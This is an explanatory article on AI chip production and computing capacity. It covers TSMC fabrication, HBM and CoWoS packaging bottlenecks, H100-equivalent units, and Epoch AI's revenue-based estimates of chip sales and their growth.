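# AI chip production capacity and the supply of computing power for AI training

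## How AI chips are made and how computing capacity is measured

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic behind modern AI. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers use them for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. People in the field call the computing capacity these chips provide "compute". By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Leaders at most major AI companies still said they wanted more chips than they could get.

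The supply of AI chips follows demand slowly because production depends on a small number of firms. Forecasting how much compute will exist in two or five years requires knowing who makes the parts and how many they can make. It also requires choosing a unit for adding up chips that differ tenfold in speed.

### One chip from design to use

Nvidia designs the Rubin GPU, which it is now bringing into full production, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates it. In its factories, or fabs, TSMC builds circuits on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Each wafer produces dozens of dies, the individual chips. A Rubin GPU contains two processor dies made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, with 336 billion transistors between them, according to Hashrate Index. The industry calls chips from its most advanced processes leading-edge logic. Their finest patterns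 require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Some dies on every wafer fail. Epoch AI estimates that the share that works, called the yield, is typically between 50 and 85 percent at advanced nodes and falls as dies get larger.

A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time if it relied on ordinary memory. Chip designers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM, a class of working memory. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks holding a total of 288 gigabytes, as Tom's Hardware reported at the launch. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM and ship it to TSMC. TSMC then joins the memory and processor dies into one unit using CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), its version of advanced packaging. When a package fails, its dies and memory become scrap too. Epoch AI assumes that the processor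 dies are complete about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale.

Server makers then put the chips into machines. Nvidia's standard Rubin system is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Taiwanese manufacturers assemble many of these racks, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro have long built and sold servers around Nvidia's chips. Finally, the buyer needs a data centre with power, cooling and network links to run the rack. The buyer is often a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google).

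Other designers divide the early steps differently. Google sets the architecture of its TPU, while the chip firm Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon designs Trainium through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. Both companies' chips are still made in the same fabs and use memory from the same suppliers. Huawei is the large exception, because US export controls forced it to use a separate manufacturing chain.

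Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how concentrated the market for each of these steps was in 2025. The index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
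| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Taiwan, 92% | no figure |
| AI accelerators | one firm, 86% | no figure |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

The 92 percent for logic is a country's share. For TSMC itself, Epoch AI uses a figure of 90 percent of the world's most advanced capacity, with a range of 85 to 95 percent. Nvidia's 86 percent is well above Epoch AI's own count, in which the company accounts for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66 percent of their computing capacity. Market trackers may be leaving out chips that Google and Amazon build for themselves, which Epoch AI includes. Server assembly is the least concentrated step in the supply chain, and Nvidia counts more than 80 partners for its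 rack design.

Memory suppliers' market shares also shift quickly, but AI chip buyers still depend on the same three companies. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (the total is 101 because of rounding). Those shares imply an HHI of about 3,900, down from about 4,250 a quarter earlier. The market researcher Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

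### Units, and a shipment converted between them

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The work done in a whole training run, for instance, is measured in FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Because the raw numbers run to nineteen digits and more, analysts prefer the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, defines a chip's H100e as its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100.

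A chip's rated speed depends on whether the arithmetic is dense and on how many bits each number has. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in 8-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. According to an earlier datasheet, Nvidia (2024), the asterisk means that the figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The dense speed, without sparsity, is half that, or 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so the H100's dense 16-bit rating is about 990 teraFLOP/s.

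Ten Rubin racks contain 720 GPUs. Nvidia rates each GPU at 17.5 petaFLOP/s (17,500 teraFLOP/s) in dense 8-bit arithmetic and 4 petaFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| | Dense 8-bit | Dense 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin GPU in H100e | 17.5 ÷ 1.979 = 8.8 | 4 ÷ 0.99 = 4.0 |
| Shipment in FLOP/s | 1.26 × 10^19 | 2.88 × 10^18 |
| Shipment in H100e | about 6,370 | about 2,910 |
| FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 |

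Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated peak speed that a real workload achieves. The 40 percent used here is an illustration. The last row is peak speed multiplied by utilisation and by the 2.59 million seconds in 30 days.

The same 720 chips therefore count as 6,370 or 2,910 H100e, depending on the number format. The format matters for Rubin because its 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed. Epoch AI argues that the choice rarely matters, since speed usually scales inversely with the length of the numbers, and this held for the previous generation. Nvidia's B300 runs at 5 petaFLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic, according to Wccftech, and Verda's rack figures put its 16-bit speed at exactly half that, so it counts as 2.5 H100e in either format. As Rubin chips take over sales, counts of the same shipments in different formats will diverge by up to a factor of 2.2.

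Another measure, which Epoch AI uses for performance per dollar, multiplies operations by the length of the numbers. This removes the problem for the H100 and the B300 but not for Rubin, which reaches 140 quadrillion bit-operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 64 quadrillion in 16-bit. Ratings for 8-bit arithmetic can also depend on the type of number. Nvidia lists a B300 rack at 720 petaFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers with a fractional part but only 24 for 8-bit whole numbers, while the H100 handles both at the same speed. Epoch AI uses the higher 8-bit rating. It chose 8-bit because it believes the major laboratories now use that format widely for training as well as inference.

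AI capacity is also measured in gigawatts, the power that chips and their supporting equipment draw together. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, so the ten racks need about 1.8 megawatts (0.0018 gigawatts). An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. By those figures, a gigawatt runs about 700,000 H100s, or 400,000 Rubin GPUs equivalent to 3.5 million H100e at 8 bits. The Rubin figure is a vendor's design value, and real sites may fall short of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon filled with Trainium2 chips for the AI developer Anthropic, has about 700,000 H100e on 1.1 gigawatts. A forecast in gigawatts is therefore a poor guide to compute unless it specifies the generation of chips.

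None of these units measures useful output directly. Inference in particular often depends on how quickly memory can supply data and chips can exchange it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Stock, flow and chips that are not yet running

The stock of compute is the amount that exists on a given date, and the flow is the amount that suppliers add in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI calculates the stock by adding up sales, without subtracting chips that owners have retired. This omission is tolerable while sales grow fast. If annual sales multiply by about 2.5 each year, as they have since 2024, compute sold more than two years ago makes up only 1 ÷ 2.5², or 16 percent, of all the compute ever sold. If sales leveled off, that share would rise and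 retirements would start to matter.

Epoch AI tries to count chips on delivery, but buyers then need time to install them, so the number of chips sold exceeds the number running. If the delay averages three months and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the running stock is about 20 percent smaller than the stock sold. Some chips reach a buyer late or never. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly held around 700,000 finished H200s, a close relative of the H100, which had used up wafers, memory and packaging but had earned no revenue. AI developers also rent much of the compute they use, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* estimates the compute a developer uses separately from the compute it owns.

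### The scarcest input sets output

A package with one HBM stack missing is not a slightly slower chip. It is unfinished. With fixed needs per chip, output equals whatever the scarcest input allows, and economists call that input the binding constraint. For a chip that needs two processor dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot, the rule is:

output = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (packaging slots)

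Imagine a quarter with 2.4 million good dies, 6.4 million HBM stacks and 600,000 packaging slots. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Dies allow | HBM allows | Packaging allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Packaging grows by half | 1,200,000 | 800,000 | 900,000 | 800,000 |
| HBM then doubles | 1,200,000 | 1,600,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
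| Packaging then doubles | 1,200,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,200,000 |

Increasing packaging capacity by 50% raises chip output by only a third, because memory runs short first. Doubling the memory supply then raises output by only an eighth. In the last row, dies are the limit, although their supply has not changed.

Epoch AI estimates that four US designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used 99 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC expanded quickly, and by the fourth quarter their share had fallen to 84 percent, but they were using 97 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The concentration of a market doesn't reliably show which input will limit production. ASML's monopoly on EUV lithography machines is the most extreme in the supply chain, but the shortage that year was in HBM, which has three suppliers.

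Real supply chains depart from the rule in two ways. First, the amount of each input needed per chip changes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so a given amount of memory now goes into far fewer chips. Second, AI chip designers can get more of an input by outbidding its other buyers. The same four designers used only about 10 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025, which left them room to outbid makers of phones and laptops, but they already took about 90 percent of HBM and had few other buyers to outbid. Further down the chain, the rule applies again to electricity, because chips stay in warehouses until there is power to run them.

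### Who publishes the figures

Chip companies know their own order books but publish only selected parts of them. Nvidia reports revenue for whole divisions every quarter but rarely says how many of each chip it has sold. Its statements can mislead. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs (the B200 and B300). Epoch AI worked out that he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so the number of packages was three million. Suppliers also have an interest in how tight the market looks. A Micron executive called the memory shortage the worst mismatch of supply and demand in 25 years. That may well have been accurate, but Micron earns more when memory is scarce.

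Research institutes estimate computing capacity from outside the companies. Epoch AI combines company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates, and tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. It publishes its data free, along with its methods and error ranges, most of which span a factor of about two. The quality of its estimates varies by company. It knows Nvidia best, but its revenue-based model gave an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, while Nvidia's own statement implied three million. It knows least about Amazon. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) started from two data centres with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, judged that these held around half of Amazon's total, and estimated two to three million in all.

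Industry analysts such as SemiAnalysis, TrendForce and Counterpoint often have more detailed data, which they sell. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists capacity planners at AI laboratories and large cloud firms among the users of its data. Outsiders see only part of what these firms produce. For example, SemiAnalysis has published how fast Trainium production grew, but not the absolute volumes. Even *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), an article introducing an open-source benchmark, was marked for paying readers.

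Investment banks write for people who trade the suppliers' shares, and they don't always publish their methods. However, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) describes how Bernstein estimated HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026. The bank added up South Korean exports from the regions where each company makes or packages its memory, and concluded that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix, with sales of $8.7 billion to SK hynix's $7.6 billion. Exports from SK hynix's regions nearly doubled in September alone, so the ranking may depend partly on when shipments left the country.

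Governments also publish estimates, which sometimes differ widely from others. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 200,000, while SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 and Bernstein 700,000. You et al. suspect that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely within China.

Academic authors usually disclose their methods more fully than other sources do, but have less first-hand information. Akimitsu publishes the code and the source of every number, and grades each number by how directly it can be observed, while the rest of the field mostly relies on proprietary estimates. But the packaging score of 8,100 is the square of 90, a figure from TrendForce. The memory score comes from Counterpoint, whose market shares Epoch AI also uses for its quarterly estimates of HBM supply. An academic paper, a research institute and a newspaper may therefore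 agree about memory because all three rely on one firm's estimate.

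## How much AI computing capacity exists and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's chip sales database is the most complete public attempt to estimate the world's total AI computing capacity. It adds up estimates for each chip designer, based on whatever evidence each company offers.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells from its revenue, because the company reports it every quarter and separates compute from networking. Compute brought in $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the next. Epoch AI subtracts the few percent that comes from software and cloud rental, then divides the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they present results. In the spring of 2025, for example, they said the Blackwell generation made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue. Epoch AI then divides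 each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100 equivalents (H100e).

The table below gives a worked example of a simplified quarter, with round numbers close to those from Nvidia's third quarter of 2025. Compute revenue is $40 billion, and 97 percent of it ($38.8 billion) comes from hardware.

| Chip | Share of revenue | Price | GPUs | H100e per GPU | H100e |
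|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 8% | $25,000 | 124,000 | 1 | 124,000 |
| B200 | 32% | $37,000 | 336,000 | 2.5 | 840,000 |
| B300 | 60% | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.5 | 1,353,000 |
| Total | 100% | | 1,001,000 | | 2,317,000 |

For the real quarter, Epoch AI estimates 2.37 million H100e.

The price per GPU is uncertain because Nvidia sells some GPUs alone and some inside complete servers, whose other parts also count as compute revenue, and because large buyers negotiate discounts in private. For a B300 in its usual server, Epoch AI gives a plausible range of about $38,000 to $49,000. In the example, the lower price implies 613,000 B300s and a quarterly total of 2.50 million H100e, while the higher price implies 475,000 B300s and a total of 2.15 million H100e.

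Prices, revenue shares and the hardware fraction are all uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90 percent of results form the 90 percent interval. For B300s sold in the third quarter of 2025, the interval is 461,000 to 638,000 chips. For Google's newest chip in the same quarter, the TPU v7, it is 24,000 to 78,000, so the upper bound is more than three times the lower.

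Google's interval is wide because the company buys its TPUs through Broadcom and publishes neither volumes nor prices. Epoch AI therefore works from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025, and its executives indicated that custom processors made up some 65 percent of that, or $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of the $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the processor dies, memory, packaging, board and testing. At a gross margin of 60 percent, cost is 40 percent of the price, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. The same chip would sell for $10,000 at a margin of 50 percent and about $14,300 at 65 percent. Analysts disagree about the margin, and outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

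AMD said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in revenue in 2024, but it usually reports their revenue together with that of its server processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow the AI chips' share of the combined figure to between 25 and 40 percent. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead weighs other analysts' chip counts. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold 117,436 units in 2025, according to its annual report. Excluding about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices leaves roughly 110,000 AI accelerators, but published speeds for that model conflict, so the resulting estimate of 29,000 H100e is much less certain than the chip count.

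### Three disclosures that tested the estimates

Companies have occasionally disclosed totals that allow a comparison. Nvidia's chief executive gave figures through October 2025, excluding China, for the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and for Blackwell. In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

| Chip | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
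| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Trainium2 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

Epoch AI had raised its assumed Hopper prices partly because of Nvidia's disclosure, so the agreement on Hopper is not a fully independent check of its estimates. The Blackwell gap suggests that Epoch AI's intervals are too narrow. The upper ends of its intervals for every quarter of Blackwell sales add up to 2.97 million, still slightly below Nvidia's figure. For chance alone to explain this, sales in every quarter would have had to be at the top of their range. Nvidia's number may be rounded, and cheaper Blackwell variants may have sold better than the model assumes, but an error in the assumed price would affect all quarters together, and separate quarterly intervals don't show that.

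Epoch AI's largest error was in its estimate of Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 its database included a note that it was "relatively confident" the total was above two million, but Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million. About a million were online at Amazon's two largest sites for Anthropic at the end of 2025, so by Amazon's figure those sites held nearly three quarters of all Trainium2 chips, rather than the half Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's figure and openly describes its earlier error.

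The three errors nearly cancel in the world total, but only by chance. Taking the companies' figures at face value would add about 1.2 million H100e of Blackwell chips and remove 0.3 million of Hopper and 0.7 million of Trainium2, a net change of less than 1 percent. This doesn't make estimates for single companies any more accurate.

### The size of the stock

The first release of Epoch AI's chip sales data put global AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to 8 January 2026. Those chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load.

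Epoch AI later put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The difference is mostly a matter of bookkeeping, not of five million new chips in a few weeks. "More than 15 million" was a cautious floor, since the quarterly table behind the database added up to 18.1 million in late January. Correcting Trainium2 takes off 0.7 million. The table also stopped at the end of October for Nvidia, at the start of November for Google and at the end of September for AMD. If they went on selling at their third-quarter pace, the missing weeks add 2.3 million, which brings the total to 19.7 million. (The number of physical chips was also roughly 20 million, but only because weak and strong chips happened to average about one H100 each.)

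| Designer | H100e in the January table | Share | Share after the Trainium2 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 million | 63% | 66% |
| Google | 3.1 million | 17% | 18% |
| Amazon | 1.9 million | 10% | 7% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% | 4% |

The estimate of Amazon's share is still the weakest. The disclosure settled the number of Trainium2 chips, but Epoch AI left their successor, Trainium3, out of the 2025 total for lack of evidence, and it estimates the number of Amazon's older chips at between 200,000 and a million. The estimate for Huawei is the next weakest, and the database describes its intervals for Huawei as "relatively unprincipled". The count also omits chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which Epoch AI believes make up less than 10 percent of the world's stock.

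Epoch AI updated the database again on 24 November 2026, and its published growth rates allow a rough estimate of the stock by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it ended that year at 20 million H100e, suppliers sold about 13 million during the year. If sales then grew 2.5-fold, they would reach 33 million in 2026, bringing the stock to about 42 million at the end of September and 53 million at the end of December. This extrapolation assumes smooth growth, but actual sales are uneven.

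Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent to roughly 800,000, and the computing power of the average chip rose from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e as Google moved to faster models. The January table lists 0.8 million H100e of TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, so shipments grew 2.5-fold over the year, about as fast as the market.

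### Why the growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

In early 2026 Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, measured in H100e, and estimated that sales had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, sales double about every 7 months. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which the institute published in late October, reports a lower rate of about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Over four years, the higher rate would multiply quarterly sales by 119 and the lower rate by 39.

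The two calculations differ mainly in their starting dates. Nvidia's rows in the January table allow a like-for-like comparison across the whole period.

| Third quarter | Nvidia sales, H100e | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6 times |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4 times |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.9 times |

Computing capacity grew unusually fast in 2023, about sixfold across all designers by Epoch AI's estimate, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Moving the start of the trend line from 2022 to 2024 leaves out that rush, so the published rate could fall from 3.3 to 2.5 without any new slowdown in 2026. The 2.5 is just below the older interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but that interval describes the uncertainty about a single constant rate, and growth was not constant.

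A gap in the data also pushed the older rate up a little. The database covers Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024, so their sales appear all at once. Epoch AI judged the effect minimal because the three made up less than 10 percent of production at that point. But in its own data, they account for about 25 percent of the compute sold that quarter, and more than 20 percent after the Trainium2 correction. The artificial jump is therefore larger than Epoch AI assumed, though small compared with the real growth in 2023.

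Growth slowed when the first rush for H100s ended. It is much less clear whether it has slowed again since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a second slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, so ordinary variation between quarters around a steady rate could produce the same pattern. Epoch AI also suggests that the market may have been in a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its Rubin chips and had recognised no revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

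Prices and speeds in the database show how such a lull arises. An H100 costs $25,000, so $100,000 buys four, or 4 H100e. The same money buys 6.8 H100e in B200s, which cost $37,000 each. The next chip, the B300, has more memory but the same 8-bit rating, and it costs $43,000, so $100,000 buys only 5.8 H100e. Compute grew faster than spending as buyers moved from the H100 to the B200, then more slowly as they moved on to the B300.

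Rubin will have a large opposite effect. A Rubin GPU counts for 3.5 times as much as a B300 in 8-bit arithmetic, but only 1.6 times as much in 16-bit. If measured growth jumped once Rubin sales entered the data, that would be weak evidence that factories were expanding faster, because much of the jump would come from Nvidia's design and the choice of number format.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

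H100e also don't account for memory. Nvidia charges more for the B300 than for the B200 mainly because it has about 100 gigabytes more memory, which doesn't raise its H100e rating. The database likewise treats the H200 as identical to the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The mismatch between price and H100e rating is larger among Google's chips. A TPU v5p counts as 0.46 H100e and a v6e as 0.93, yet Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $6,000 for the v5p and $4,100 for the v6e. The v5p has far more memory, which makes it worth the price for some work.

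Memory matters most for inference. To produce each piece of text, chips have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. Large models also run on many chips that have to exchange results. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

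Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines this index with the sales data to estimate that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. The ratio of these growth rates implies that each H100e in the stock could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. Errors in the number of chips sold affect both growth rates, so the ratio is probably more reliable than either one.

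The 4.6 growth rate is the better guide to how many AI agents the world's chips can run, at least for the kind of workload the index represents. It is of little use for estimating training capacity, because training processes large batches of data and so does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. Growth in H100e is the better guide for training, though communication between chips also matters.

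### From chips sold to chips in use

The database counts chips at slightly different points depending on the designer. It counts Nvidia's chips in the quarter when Nvidia recognises the revenue, and Google's once Broadcom has made them. Amazon's figures use the term "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Nvidia's fiscal quarters also end a month later than calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts them by assuming constant sales within each quarter, which makes it less clear when sales of a new chip generation began. These issues have little effect on the yearly trend, but they make the figure for a single quarter less reliable.

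The delay before chips are in use has a larger effect. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between Nvidia's sale of chips and OpenAI's ability to use them. With a three-month lag, about 33 million of the 42 million H100e extrapolated for the end of September 2026 would be in operation.

Retirements have had less effect so far. Epoch AI assumes that chips last three to six years. The chips in the January table that were sold before 2024 total 1.6 million H100e, and retiring all of them would have reduced the stock at the end of 2025 by only 8 percent.

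Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on company accounts. Most AI chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data centre, and officials record the goods and their destination. In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which uses these records to estimate how much of the world's compute has gone to each country. It adds data on domestic production, because chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China never pass through customs. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

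The explorer estimates countries' shares, so it can't confirm the world total, but it can be compared with the sales data. In the January table, Huawei's chips and the models Nvidia made for China come to about 6 percent of all compute after the Trainium2 correction. China's share in the customs data should be somewhat higher, because China also bought standard Nvidia chips before US export controls began in late 2022, and the sales table doesn't record where those went. Another reason is that the explorer covers most of another year of trade.

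## Advanced packaging and the tracing of chips back to their components

Sales data show how many AI chips exist, but not what limited their production. To find out, Epoch AI works backwards from finished chips to the wafers, memory and packaging that went into them, and compares the totals with what factories could supply. This method identifies advanced packaging as the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025. The packaging shortage then eased as memory ran short, but packaging is scarce again in 2026.

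### What CoWoS does

A processor and its HBM exchange data over thousands of parallel wires. A conventional package connects dies through a substrate, a small circuit board whose wiring is too coarse to fit that many wires in the space available. TSMC's CoWoS adds an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much finer wiring. The processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on the interposer, and the substrate carries the assembly. Conventional packaging can't provide the density of connections that modern AI chips need, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so a designer who can't get CoWoS can't use a conventional package instead.

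The original version, CoWoS-S, uses one continuous piece of silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges inside a cheaper layer carry the densest connections. Early CoWoS-L packages failed more often until a change to the masks (the stencils for printing circuit patterns) fixed the problem in late 2024.

TSMC builds these packages on 300-millimetre wafers, so a package's size determines how many chips a wafer yields. The table below shows how many fit in a regular grid, leaving out a 3-millimetre rim. It gives sizes in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres.

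| Package | Reticles | Packages per wafer | Wafer area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 type, 34 × 50 mm | 2.0 | 28 | 67% |
| B300 type, 52 × 56 mm | 3.4 | 16 | 66% |
| Square, 66 mm | 5 | 12 | 73% |
| Square, 88 mm | 9 | 5 | 55% |
| Square, 110 mm | 14 | 2 | 34% |

The first two sizes are rough estimates from the areas of the dies and memory stacks. TSMC already makes five-reticle packages and is developing versions with 9 and 14, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. Going from 5 to 14 reticles makes a package 2.8 times larger but cuts the number per wafer from twelve to two, because big squares fit badly in a circle. (A longer, narrower shape would allow three.)

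A packaging wafer can hold fewer packages and still provide more compute. A wafer of 28 H100s provides 28 H100e, while a wafer of 16 B300s provides 40 H100e. A forecast that assumes a fixed number of chips per wafer will therefore overstate the number of packages, but if it also assumes a fixed speed per chip, it may still understate the compute.

### From chips sold to wafers used

Epoch AI starts from its estimates of quarterly chip sales and shifts them back in time. To reflect the eight-week lag between packaging and sale, it assigns two thirds of the packaging and memory to the quarter before the sale and one third to the quarter of the sale. For processor dies, which have a ten-week lag, the split is 10/13 and 3/13.

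Unsold chips also use up capacity. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of that to GPUs and divides it by the estimated production cost of each model. The 700,000 unsold H200s, for example, cost about $3,480 each and account for $2.4 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of unfinished chips have entered packaging and the rest have used only logic wafers.

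Export controls provided a test of these cost estimates. When the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that sum corresponds to 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, the same range as in independent reports. Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold those companies' chip inventories, which don't appear in the companies' own accounts. Epoch AI therefore extrapolates the two companies' production, and probably undercounts the chips they use.

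The model then converts chips into components:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes every component. For CoWoS, a designer's share of a quarter's supply is then:

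share = (⅓ of the wafers for this quarter's sales + ⅔ of the wafers for next quarter's sales + wafers in unsold chips) ÷ all CoWoS wafers that TSMC could process

### One quarter's B300s

The previous section's simplified example for the third quarter of 2025 assumed sales of 541,000 B300s. Each B300 has two processor dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. Suppose each die measures 25 by 32 millimetres, so 67 fit on a wafer, and 70 percent of them work. Suppose also that 16 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, 94 percent of packages work, and HBM costs $15 per gigabyte. The yields are in line with Epoch AI's ranges, but the layouts and the memory price are illustrative.

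| Input | Needed in total | Used in the second quarter | World supply that quarter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 36,000 | 24,000 | 153,000 | 16% |
| Logic wafers | 24,500 | 18,900 | 927,000 | 2% |
| HBM | $2.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $7.9 billion | 21% |

The same chips' share of packaging was eight times their share of leading-edge logic. The remaining third of the CoWoS wafers, 12,000, falls in the third quarter. If Nvidia sold 700,000 B300s in the fourth quarter, those would add another 31,000 wafers, bringing the total for the two quarters to 24 percent of the 178,000 wafers TSMC could process.

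TSMC and the chip designers disclose few of these parameters. If only 14 packages fit on a wafer, for example, the 541,000 chips need 41,000 CoWoS wafers instead of 36,000. As with its sales estimates, Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. This one uses 10,000 draws and varies each parameter independently. An error in the number of chips sold raises or lowers all three shares together, so the comparison between inputs is more reliable than any single share.

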